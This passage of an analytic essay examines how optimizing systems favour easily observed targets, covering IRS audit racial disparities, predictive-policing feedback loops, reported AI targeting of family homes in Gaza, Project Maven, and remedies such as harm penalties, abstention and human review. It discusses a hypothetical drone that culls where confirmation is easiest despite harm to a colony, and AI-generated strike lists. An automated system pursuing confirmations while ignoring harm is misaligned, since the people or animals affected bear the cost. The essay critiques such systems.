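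To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing claimants to audit. The table uses the lower estimate of the racial gap, and every method audits about 1.45% of claimants.

| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
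| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows with true amounts show what an agency with perfect foresight would do. An agency that detected overclaimed credits perfectly would still audit Black claimants more, while one that detected all missing tax imperfectly would audit them less. What the agency tries to detect therefore matters at least as much as how well it detects it.

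The reason is that Black claimants and other claimants tend to have different errors on their returns. The largest amounts of missing tax come from business owners who hide enough income to appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Errors in claiming credits often concern children. The child must usually be a relative and live with the claimant for more than half the year, so someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often can't claim for that child. Auditors found errors about dependents on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns.

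With perfect foresight, an agency looking for overclaimed credits would choose returns that understate the tax by $9,595 on average, and 80% of them would have errors about dependents. If it looked for missing tax of any kind, the average understatement would be $22,578, and 86% of the returns would understate business income.

Poor prediction widens the gap between the two groups' audit rates, which is about 1.1 percentage points with perfect foresight about credits, 1.75 with predictions and 1.96 in the agency's actual audits. One possible cause is that birth records used to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the claimant is Black. Better records could remove some of the disparity, but not the part that comes from focusing on credits.

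Predicting the amount instead of the probability would not remove that part either. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the gap among claimants. A model that predicts the dollar value of overclaimed credits still does not account for hidden business income.

Targeting all missing tax would cost the IRS more because it would shift audits toward claimants with substantial business income. Auditing one of them costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the number of audits stayed the same, the share of audits on these claimants would rise from 3% to 93%, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. The researchers estimate that the extra tax found would be worth much more than the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of skilled auditors would have to do fewer audits in the short term.

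The focus on credits was originally a political choice. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement by the Clinton administration. No law requires the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other missing tax, so the agency could change its objective without waiting for Congress.

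### Letters that nobody answers

The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of tax credit claimants by mail, and about two thirds take place before it pays the refund. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the agency keeps the disputed money and records the audit as having changed the return. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that 25% to 36% of audits in the main selection programme ended this way in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

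The agency's main measure of success is a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave a return as it was. Suppose 100 audits are opened, of which 60 confirm a mistake, 10 find none and 30 get no reply. The no-change rate is 10%. Leaving out the people who didn't reply raises it to 14%. If half of those people had filled in their returns correctly, the true rate would be 25%.

The confirmation probability is therefore highest for people who are unlikely to answer a letter. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. People with low incomes also move more often, have more trouble reading English and are less likely to have bank records to prove their claims. When these difficulties stop an eligible person from defending a claim, the audit looks successful.

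Until 2024, the selection programme used a scoring model based on patterns in old audits. Each rule in the model had a confidence value for predicting whether an audit would change the return, and the agency selected returns from the highest score down until it reached its planned number of audits. GAO warns that relying on past results could lead the agency to choose people who are unlikely to reply instead of people who have made mistakes.

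Some of these successes may be false, unlike the drone's confirmed culls, but how many is uncertain. IRS officials said that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who didn't reply, and that the agency's estimates overstate noncompliance by a similar amount for Black and other taxpayers. If they are right, counting a failure to reply as a success inflates the agency's record but explains less of the racial gap.

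In either case, audits burden the people audited. Many people with low incomes rely on their refunds for rent, car repairs or healthcare. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that eligible people can lose the credit because they can't manage the audit process, and that a bad experience may discourage them from claiming it again. It also reports that the IRS can finish an average audit of a claimant in five hours. These audits appeal to the agency because they take it little time, which is partly because the taxpayer has to supply the proof.

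### The agency's response

Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told Congress in 2023 that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings and would not use race in choosing audits. That September, the IRS (2023) said its own research had confirmed the general results. It promised to substantially reduce mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits, changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and began testing two new selection methods.

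The agency introduced a new scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the model chose mostly different returns from the old one and had a lower no-change rate. But a high share of the people it chose failed to reply or sent too little evidence, so GAO cautions that the model may still be biased.

The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) calls the changes promising but concludes that there is too little data to judge whether they will work. It also questions the IRS's claim that dishonest tax preparers contributed to the gap. The IRS estimates that Black taxpayers make up 20% of credit claimants and 26% of claimants who use high-risk preparers. Even if the IRS had audited only clients of those preparers, chosen at random, it would have audited Black claimants about 1.4 times as often as others, but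 the actual ratio was at least 2.9.

The committee gives more weight to funding. The IRS budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021, and the agency lost more of the senior staff who handle complicated returns than of the staff who audit credit claimants. Congress provided about $79 billion in 2022 to rebuild the agency, which planned to spend part of it on auditing wealthy people and large businesses. But later laws cancelled or blocked over half of that money, GAO reported in June 2026. GAO had written in an earlier letter that the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its key tax examiners and revenue officers to staff cuts by May 2025.

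In mid-2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations on audit selection as open, including one to calculate the no-change rate without unanswered letters. Its latest notes dated from January 2025, so the IRS may have made progress since. None of these GAO documents includes a new estimate of the racial gap. The shortage of money and staff is concerning because an agency with a smaller budget has more reason to concentrate on places that need few resources to search.

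### Patrols that create their own records

Police departments have a more severe version of the selective labels problem. Officers discover crime only where they patrol, and some departments use software trained on the resulting records to decide where to send officers next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this feedback can make small differences between neighbourhoods look enormous.

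One model of predictive policing represents recorded crimes in neighbourhoods A and B as red and black balls in an urn. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The more records a neighbourhood has, the more often the officer goes there and the more records it gains.

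If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the urn does not correct itself towards an equal split of patrols. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so A could end up with 10% or 90% of patrols by luck. If it starts with more red balls because A was policed more heavily in the past, A will probably keep getting more patrols.

If crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. When B has a share s of the balls, the expected share of new balls that match B is

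0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

This is 52.4% when s is 50%, and 90.8% when s is 90%. It is always a little more than s, B's current share, so s tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B, although the right split would be 52% to 48%.

The drift can take a very long time. If the neighbourhoods start with equal records and luck plays no part, B's share reaches 90% only after A's records have grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The theorem establishes the long-run outcome but doesn't show that a real police department would reach it. The drift is much faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, as many systems do.

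To test more realistic conditions, Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed 609 incidents in the busiest area and 7 in another area chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. But estimates from public health surveys suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as common in the busiest area. The simulated urn started with these records, and each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the busiest area moved towards 100%, although the estimated drug use justified only 61%.

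Residents also report crimes, and these reports don't depend on where officers patrol. When residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the busiest area about 66% of patrols in the long run, instead of the correct 61%. Compared with the second-busiest area, it gets 60% instead of the correct 57%. Reports therefore remove most of the error in this example. This assumes, as the model does, that residents everywhere report crime equally reliably.

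### Filtering the records

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If A gets 90% of patrols, the police ignore 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates of 10%, the daily chance of adding a record is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for B. The extra patrols no longer produce extra records, so the proportions in the urn can approach the true ratio of crime rates. A department could get a similar effect without discarding anything by giving each record less weight where patrols are more frequent, as tax researchers do when they weight their random audits.

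The correction works without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol, a commercial system that assumes that a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, each area's share of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. With it, the share still fluctuated, but around the right level.

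These were simulations, so they don't show how much feedback occurs in any actual department. They compared two areas at a time and assumed that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. This is a serious limitation if crime is easier to see in some places. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers notice 80% of offences in one, where people deal drugs in the street, and 40% in the other, where they deal indoors. The filtered urn would eventually send two thirds of patrols to the first area, because the filter corrects for how often officers visit a place but not for how much of the crime they can see there.

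The model also has no term for the harm that patrols do to residents, so even a perfect estimate of crime would not be enough to decide whether another patrol is worth that harm.

### Catching offenders and preventing offences

Police may also reduce crime less if they try to maximize the number of searches that find something. In 2001, the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd modeled how officers with this goal decide which drivers to search for drugs. Officers prefer to search groups in which more drivers carry drugs, but drivers carry drugs less often if they expect a search. If officers care only about success and the effort a search takes, they keep shifting searches until the share that find drugs, called the hit rate, is the same in every group they search.

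Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed testing for prejudice by comparing how often searches of different racial groups succeed. On a Maryland highway, police searched Black drivers far more often than their share of traffic, but the searches succeeded at similar rates, 34% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers. The economists concluded that the police were maximizing successful searches and not acting on a dislike of Black drivers, but their test does not show whether maximizing successful searches is a good policy.

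The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that searching the group with the higher offending rate may not reduce crime the most, because groups can differ in how strongly they respond to searches. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 drivers and the police can make 400 searches. Without any searches, 30% of group X and 20% of group Y would carry drugs. Using all 400 searches on X would lower its rate only to 28%, because its drivers hardly respond, while using them on the more cautious drivers in Y would lower that group's rate to 8%.

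| Group searched | Successful searches | Drivers in X carrying drugs | Drivers in Y carrying drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 112 | 280 | 200 | 480 |
| Y | 32 | 300 | 80 | 380 |

Searching X produces more than three times as many successes but leaves 100 more people carrying drugs. A police chief who judged officers by their hit rate would choose to search X. If drivers in X responded more strongly than those in Y, searching X could be best by both measures. The argument therefore depends on how searches deter each group, which search records alone don't show.

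Jeff Dominitz and Knowles showed in 2006 that this also weakens the test for prejudice. Unprejudiced police who try to minimize crime may still produce unequal hit rates, so interpreting the rates requires knowing what the police are trying to achieve and how people respond.

A tax audit can also bring in money from people who were never audited, if it makes them more careful about their own returns. Black and colleagues leave this effect out of their revenue figures. They note that deterring many kinds of evasion might require some audits of smaller misreports, so even the ranking that finds the most missing tax may not lead people to pay the most.

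## Reports from military targeting

The gravest alleged case of acting where people are easiest to find concerns Israeli airstrikes on family homes in Gaza. The evidence is mostly what six unnamed officers told a reporter, and the Israeli military denies much of it. There is no equivalent of the IRS's random audits, which let tax researchers test several objectives on the same returns.

### The officers' account

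In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Israeli site Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience using AI to generate targets.

They said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant, based on resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. They said a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home.

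According to the officers, the army usually attacked these people at home, at night and with their families present, rather than during military activity. This was partly because the army could find them most easily at home. Almost everyone in Gaza had an address, so software could link people to houses automatically. One officer, whom the article calls A., said the army bombed homes "as a first option" and explained, "It's much easier to bomb a family's home."

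Two of the officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and that it several times accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. Another officer, B., said the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after about a week, which made attacks difficult because the army couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was in it. The limit later rose again.

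Some of what the officers described was ordinary error. They said a check of several hundred marked people found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not. The number could be higher, because B. said officers accepted lower scores on days when they ran short of targets. Officers also said a human check could take as little as 20 seconds, and the intended target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell. Better data could reduce these errors, but strikes on homes would still endanger families even if every identification were correct.

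The officers' accounts differ somewhat on timing. They said the army approved routine use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said tracking expanded to everyone on the lists some weeks later. Officers in different units may have seen different things, but outsiders can't tell because the sources are unnamed.

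### The military's reply

In a written statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military (IDF) called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a flawed understanding of military directives and international law.

The IDF describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Its procedures also require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm of striking each target, and the IDF denies carrying out strikes when the harm would be excessive. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields, and it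 rejects outright the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

The statement contradicts what the officers said about fixed civilian limits and about how carefully analysts checked the lists. It doesn't settle whether the military waited for suspects to come home, because it doesn't mention a tracking system or the timing of attacks.

A 2023 lecture provides some evidence against the denial about prediction. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of a military data-science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He added that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such software existed, but it can't show how officers used it after October 2023.

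In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argues that both sides may be largely right, because the military describes how its tools and procedures should work while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He points out that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that perhaps ten lawyers on duty could have reviewed those targets properly. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. The pace is evidence of haste, but those 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and haste alone doesn't explain a preference for striking homes.

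Outside organizations have not fully verified these reports. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its related release, *Gaza*, includes Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" among the four, but it cites media reports for the detail about family homes and does not independently confirm it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

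+972 Magazine cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, many of which died together at home. This fits the officers' account but doesn't show why the army attacked those houses. Attacks on family homes also predate the reported systems. An opinion article from Common Dreams (2021) cites UN figures for the 2014 war, in which bombings wiped out 142 families, 742 people in all, in about 50 days.

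### Policy or drift

If the officers are right, ease of observation helped determine where and when the attacks took place, and families were harmed as a result. B. said the air force would bomb the marked houses at five in the morning. Poudyal and colleagues found people's locations most predictable near that hour, although their data came from users of location-sharing services elsewhere.

The account clearly meets one of the two conditions for the failure, because harm was greater where observation was easier. It is less clear whether the objective left out that harm. Under a limit of 15, civilian deaths do count, but only once they exceed the limit. Below it, an attack expected to kill 14 bystanders is as acceptable as one expected to kill none, so the rule gives an officer no reason to give up an easy attack for a less harmful one.

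The drone's planner compared places and picked the one with the highest confirmation probability. Neither Israeli system, as the officers described it, made such a comparison. Lavender ranked people, and the tracking software watched for an event that someone had specified. A. said of the homes, "The system is built to look for them in these situations." On this reading, people decided to attack suspects at home and set the number of deaths they would accept, and the software carried out a policy that favoured moments when suspects could be observed.

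The account also contains signs of a drift towards attacking homes. Surveillance data tied people to houses, so homes were the easiest targets to find automatically. Commanders shouted for more targets, B. said, and officers supplied what the software could find. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level. If many officers behaved this way, the army as a whole could have drifted towards attacking homes without anyone weighing it against the alternatives. The optimizer would then be an organization of people and software pursuing a high number of attacks.

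Policy fits the account better than machine drift does, because someone set the civilian limit, lowered it, and raised it again after the lower limit had started to prevent attacks on occupied homes.

Several kinds of record could distinguish between the two readings. Design documents would show whether commanders asked for alerts at homes or engineers provided them because addresses were the data they had. Orders would show whether officers had to prefer homes or just received most of their alerts for targets at home. Records of opportunities the army passed up would be the most useful. If it often located the same people away from their families, with equally good information, and waited for them to go home, ease of observation would not explain the choice, but the desire for revenge that some officers described might.

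The later course of the war is an imperfect natural test of whether observability drove the attacks. The officers said the army eventually stopped attacking junior militants at home in large numbers. By then, most homes were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled, so the tracking software worked less well. If observability drove the attacks, they should have declined as tracking got worse. But the officers also attributed the change to American pressure and a wish to save bombs, and the three causes can't be separated using their testimony.

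### What the law requires besides certainty

Under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, correctly identifying a target is not enough to justify attacking it. Three duties are most relevant here.

Distinction requires an attacker to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Confidence matters most for this duty, since the attacker has to know who or what the target is. The IDF holds that a member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, and A. agreed that the law permits killing a Hamas fighter. A fighter remains a lawful target when at home.

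Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Legality depends on what the attacking commander knew beforehand, not on the outcome. Killing a junior fighter usually brings less advantage than killing an enemy commander, so it can justify fewer civilian deaths. A fixed limit for every junior suspect ignores differences in what each attack would achieve, so it matters legally whether the IDF assessed each strike individually. A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF denies that it assesses proportionality by category.

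Precaution requires an attacker to look for a less harmful way to achieve the same end. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care and feasible precautions to protect civilians. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes similar duties, and the IDF accepts a duty of precaution in its statement. Attackers must verify the target and choose methods and times of attack that reduce civilian harm. If several targets have similar military value, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

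For the drone, a confidence of 0.95 that a bird belongs to the invasive species satisfies something like the duty of distinction. Proportionality would depend on whether the damage to the colony is excessive for one cull, and precaution would depend on whether the drone could work over open ground instead.

Ease of observation matters to the duty to take precautions, because that duty covers only what is feasible. An army might argue that it could not reliably find a suspect anywhere except at home. If true, this might excuse the army from waiting for a better place to attack, but proportionality could still forbid attacking him at home.

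### Before and after Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses US strikes in Somalia using numbers rather than testimony, but it provides less evidence about observability. It compares the periods before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Project Maven there, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people and vehicles in drone footage and other images. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published its version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

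The table shows the counts relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

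Most of the increase in deaths came with the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the last row could easily be due to chance, since it corresponds to about 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

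Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison can't show that Maven increased harm either. Maven may have helped the military find more targets, which was one of its goals, but the number of strikes that used it is classified. A US military spokesperson told the joint investigation behind Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI.

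The published counts don't show whether strikes shifted towards places where Maven detected people most reliably, or whether more civilians were present there, so they can't be used to test for a preference for observable targets. Manson reports that early Maven models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, though these figures aren't specific to Somalia. If accuracy in Somalia was similar, unreliable detection would be a more obvious danger than a preference for places where detection was reliable.

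Shabibi also describes an incident during the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but gave no reliable indication of who was inside. There is no sign that the commander targeted the vehicle because it was easy to see.

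Bot Mutiny notes that the published analysis includes no Pentagon response. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the main Maven platform, said its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

Official casualty counts are far lower than those of outside monitors. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids. A later tally, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, of which US forces had confirmed five. These estimates depend on local reporting, which may miss deaths in areas that journalists can't reach. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. Later strikes will therefore be harder to study.

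### A school on an outdated map

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, Iranian authorities reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths, mostly students and teachers. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not released a final conclusion when the article appeared.

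The reported cause was bad information. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. A Lawfare commentary blames a deeply flawed target selection process, whether or not AI was involved.

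An accurate map would have shown a school and removed the reason to attack, and nothing in this reporting suggests that the military chose the school because it was easy to observe. Better information would likewise remove the reason for an attack by a drone whose confidence is mistaken. Accurately tracking a militant to his home, by contrast, would make an attack there more likely to kill him and his family.

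## Remedies and what each one costs

A remedy can prevent a failure like the drone's only if it makes the objective account for harm or keeps harm from being greater where observation is easier. Few remedies do either. Most of the others only limit the damage, and some common safeguards do not stop the worst actions.

### Counting harm or capping it

The most direct remedy is to subtract expected harm from the score, which removes the first condition. The drone then goes to open ground, where a flight scores 6, instead of the colony, where it scores 1.5. The agency gives up 25 confirmed culls per hundred flights. It also has to decide how many culls a ruined nest is worth, which reasonable people will disagree on.

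Estimates of harm usually come from sensors too, and sensors miss things. Suppose the drone's harm estimate comes from its own footage, but most of the chicks die hours after it leaves. If the footage shows only 2 of the 8 units of harm, the colony scores 7.5 and open ground still scores 6, so the drone returns to the colony. The footage would have to show more than about 44% of the harm for the drone to stay away.

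A harm term can even attract the drone to places where damage is hard to see. Suppose the confirmation probability over a reed bed is 0.80, and shooting there does harm of 6, of which the camera records 1. The reed bed then scores 7, more than open ground, although its true value is only 2. Counting harm has therefore left the agency only half a point better off than it was at the colony.

Estimates that are right on average don't fully solve this, because of the optimizer's curse. If ten sites have the same true value and the harm estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the site the drone picks will on average be about 3 units more harmful than it looks. An independent count, such as one made by people visiting the nests on foot a week later, would reveal the error, but it costs more than using footage the drone already has.

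A harm limit forbids any action whose expected harm exceeds a set level, so nobody has to decide how many culls a nest is worth. A limit of 5 rules out the colony. But the drone ignores any harm below the limit. If another site has a confirmation probability of 0.72 and harm of 4.9, a drone that ranks by confidence chooses it over open ground and gets a net value of 2.3 instead of 6. A hundred such flights do a total harm of 490 without breaking the rule. People can also change a limit when it gets in their way, as Israeli officers said the army did with its limit on civilian deaths.

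Using both a harm penalty and a harm limit is safer than using either alone. If the agency gives harm only 30% of its true weight, the colony scores 7.1 and open ground 6.7, but a harm limit of 5 still keeps the drone out of the colony. This works only if the limit uses a better estimate of harm than the drone's footage provides, since an estimate of 2 would pass both tests.

### Looking before acting

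An agency that is unsure about harm can pay for a survey before it shoots. The value of information is the average gain from choosing after the survey instead of before it. Suppose the protected birds use the colony only half the time, and shooting there does harm of 15 when they are present and 1 when they are away. The average harm is 8, as before, so without a survey the drone should go to open ground, for a value of 6. With a perfect survey, it could shoot at the colony when the protected birds are away, for a value of 8.5, and go to open ground when they are present. The average value is then 7.25, so the survey is worth up to 1.25 per flight, less any disturbance it causes.

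A single survey that misses the protected birds 30% of the time is worth nothing, because the drone should go to open ground whatever the survey finds. Even after an all-clear, there is a 23% chance that the birds are present, which makes the colony worth about 5.3, less than open ground. Two such surveys with independent errors are worth 0.73 together, because two all-clears lower that chance to 8%. An agency that tried one such survey and found it useless could wrongly conclude that surveying isn't worthwhile.

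The calculation also shows which information to ignore. Learning whether the confirmation probability at the colony is 0.90 or 1.00 would make the drone more certain, but the colony would be worth at most 2 either way, so the answer couldn't change the decision.

This assumes that the objective includes harm. For a drone that maximizes confirmed culls, a survey of nests has no value, because no result would change where the drone goes. Value-of-information calculations therefore don't remove either condition, though they make a harm term much more useful.

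Better sensors in poorly observed places can remove the second condition without anyone assigning a value to harm. If fixed cameras raised the confirmation probability on open ground from 0.70 to 0.96, even the drone that ignores harm would go there. Raising it only to 0.94 would cost nearly as much but wouldn't change where that drone goes.

Searchers who can divide their effort benefit from smaller improvements. In the earlier example with an easy cell and a hard one, suppose new equipment made the hard cell as easy to search as the other. Koopman's plan would then find the target 66.3% of the time instead of 34.7%. Effort in the easy cell would fall from 0.42 to 0.29 units, and harm would fall from 1.66 to 1.15. Most of the harm would remain because the target might still be in the easy cell and the plan still ignores the harm of searching there.

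When the targets are people, better sensing means watching those who were previously hard to watch. That exposes them to whatever the system does to the people it finds. It may also lead an agency to act more often instead of redirecting its actions to where they are more appropriate.

Random sampling can show whether harm and visibility are linked, but it removes neither condition. Tax researchers could compare objectives on the same returns because the IRS audits some at random. For the drone, suppose a coin toss decided between the colony and open ground for 5 flights in every 100, while the rest went to open ground. The random flights would lose 2.25 each on average, or about 2% of the total value. Photographs alone would avoid that loss, but they show only where the nests are. To learn how many parents fail to return after a shot, the agency has to shoot at some places it would otherwise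 have left alone.

### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also decline to act when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. On all five, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more often, but it rose less for the groups with the lowest accuracy, and for some of those groups it fell.

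In one task, models had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect tubes instead of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because they may not have been treated yet.

The effect of abstaining on the worst-off group's accuracy varied across the five datasets. When models judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell as the models abstained more, so models were more likely to be wrong about people in the group when they were more confident. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, which concerned the logical relation between pairs of sentences, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

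Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins close to zero. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1. Accuracy then rises from 80% to 93% in one group and from 60% to 68% in another, but it falls from 40% to 32% in a third because most of the model's confident answers there are wrong.

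They also compared the models with a hypothetical rule that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them across groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on their worst group. Training models to be about equally accurate on every group first solved much of the problem, and abstaining then helped every group. But this training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and developers often lack that information.

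These are gaps in accuracy, so they concern harm from errors. Abstaining, like the drone's confidence threshold, does not prevent harm from acting on correct predictions. A system will direct most of its confident actions at a group it recognizes easily, whether those actions help or hurt.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures how often current language models guess instead of abstaining. Its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A model that never abstained or gave a partial answer would score 100%, even if most of its answers were correct.

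Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting, had rates of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, at 59%, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%.

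The published scores also imply roughly how each model's answers divide up.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Out of a hundred questions, Opus gets about 7 more right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Argon is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good, because Argon gets 10 fewer questions right and only 2 or 3 fewer wrong. The right amount of guessing therefore depends on what the answers are for, and a lower hallucination rate is not always better.

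The test doesn't measure whose questions the model refuses. If a model has less information about some groups' problems, it will abstain on more of their questions and they will get less help, even if its answers never mislead them.

### Asking a person

Most systems that defer to a person do so when their confidence is low. For the drone, that rule would send the open-ground flights to a reviewer and let the colony flights go ahead unchecked. A better trigger is expected harm. Suppose every flight with expected harm above 5 needs approval, and the reviewer redirects 60% of the colony flights to open ground. Harm per hundred flights falls from 800 to 380, and the average value of a flight rises from 1.5 to 4.2.

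The reviewer has to judge whether the action is appropriate. Someone who sees a close-up of a bird and is asked only whether it belongs to the invasive species will identify it correctly and approve nearly every shot over the colony. A reviewer can help only with a wider picture, a map of nests, or other information that the confidence score doesn't already include.

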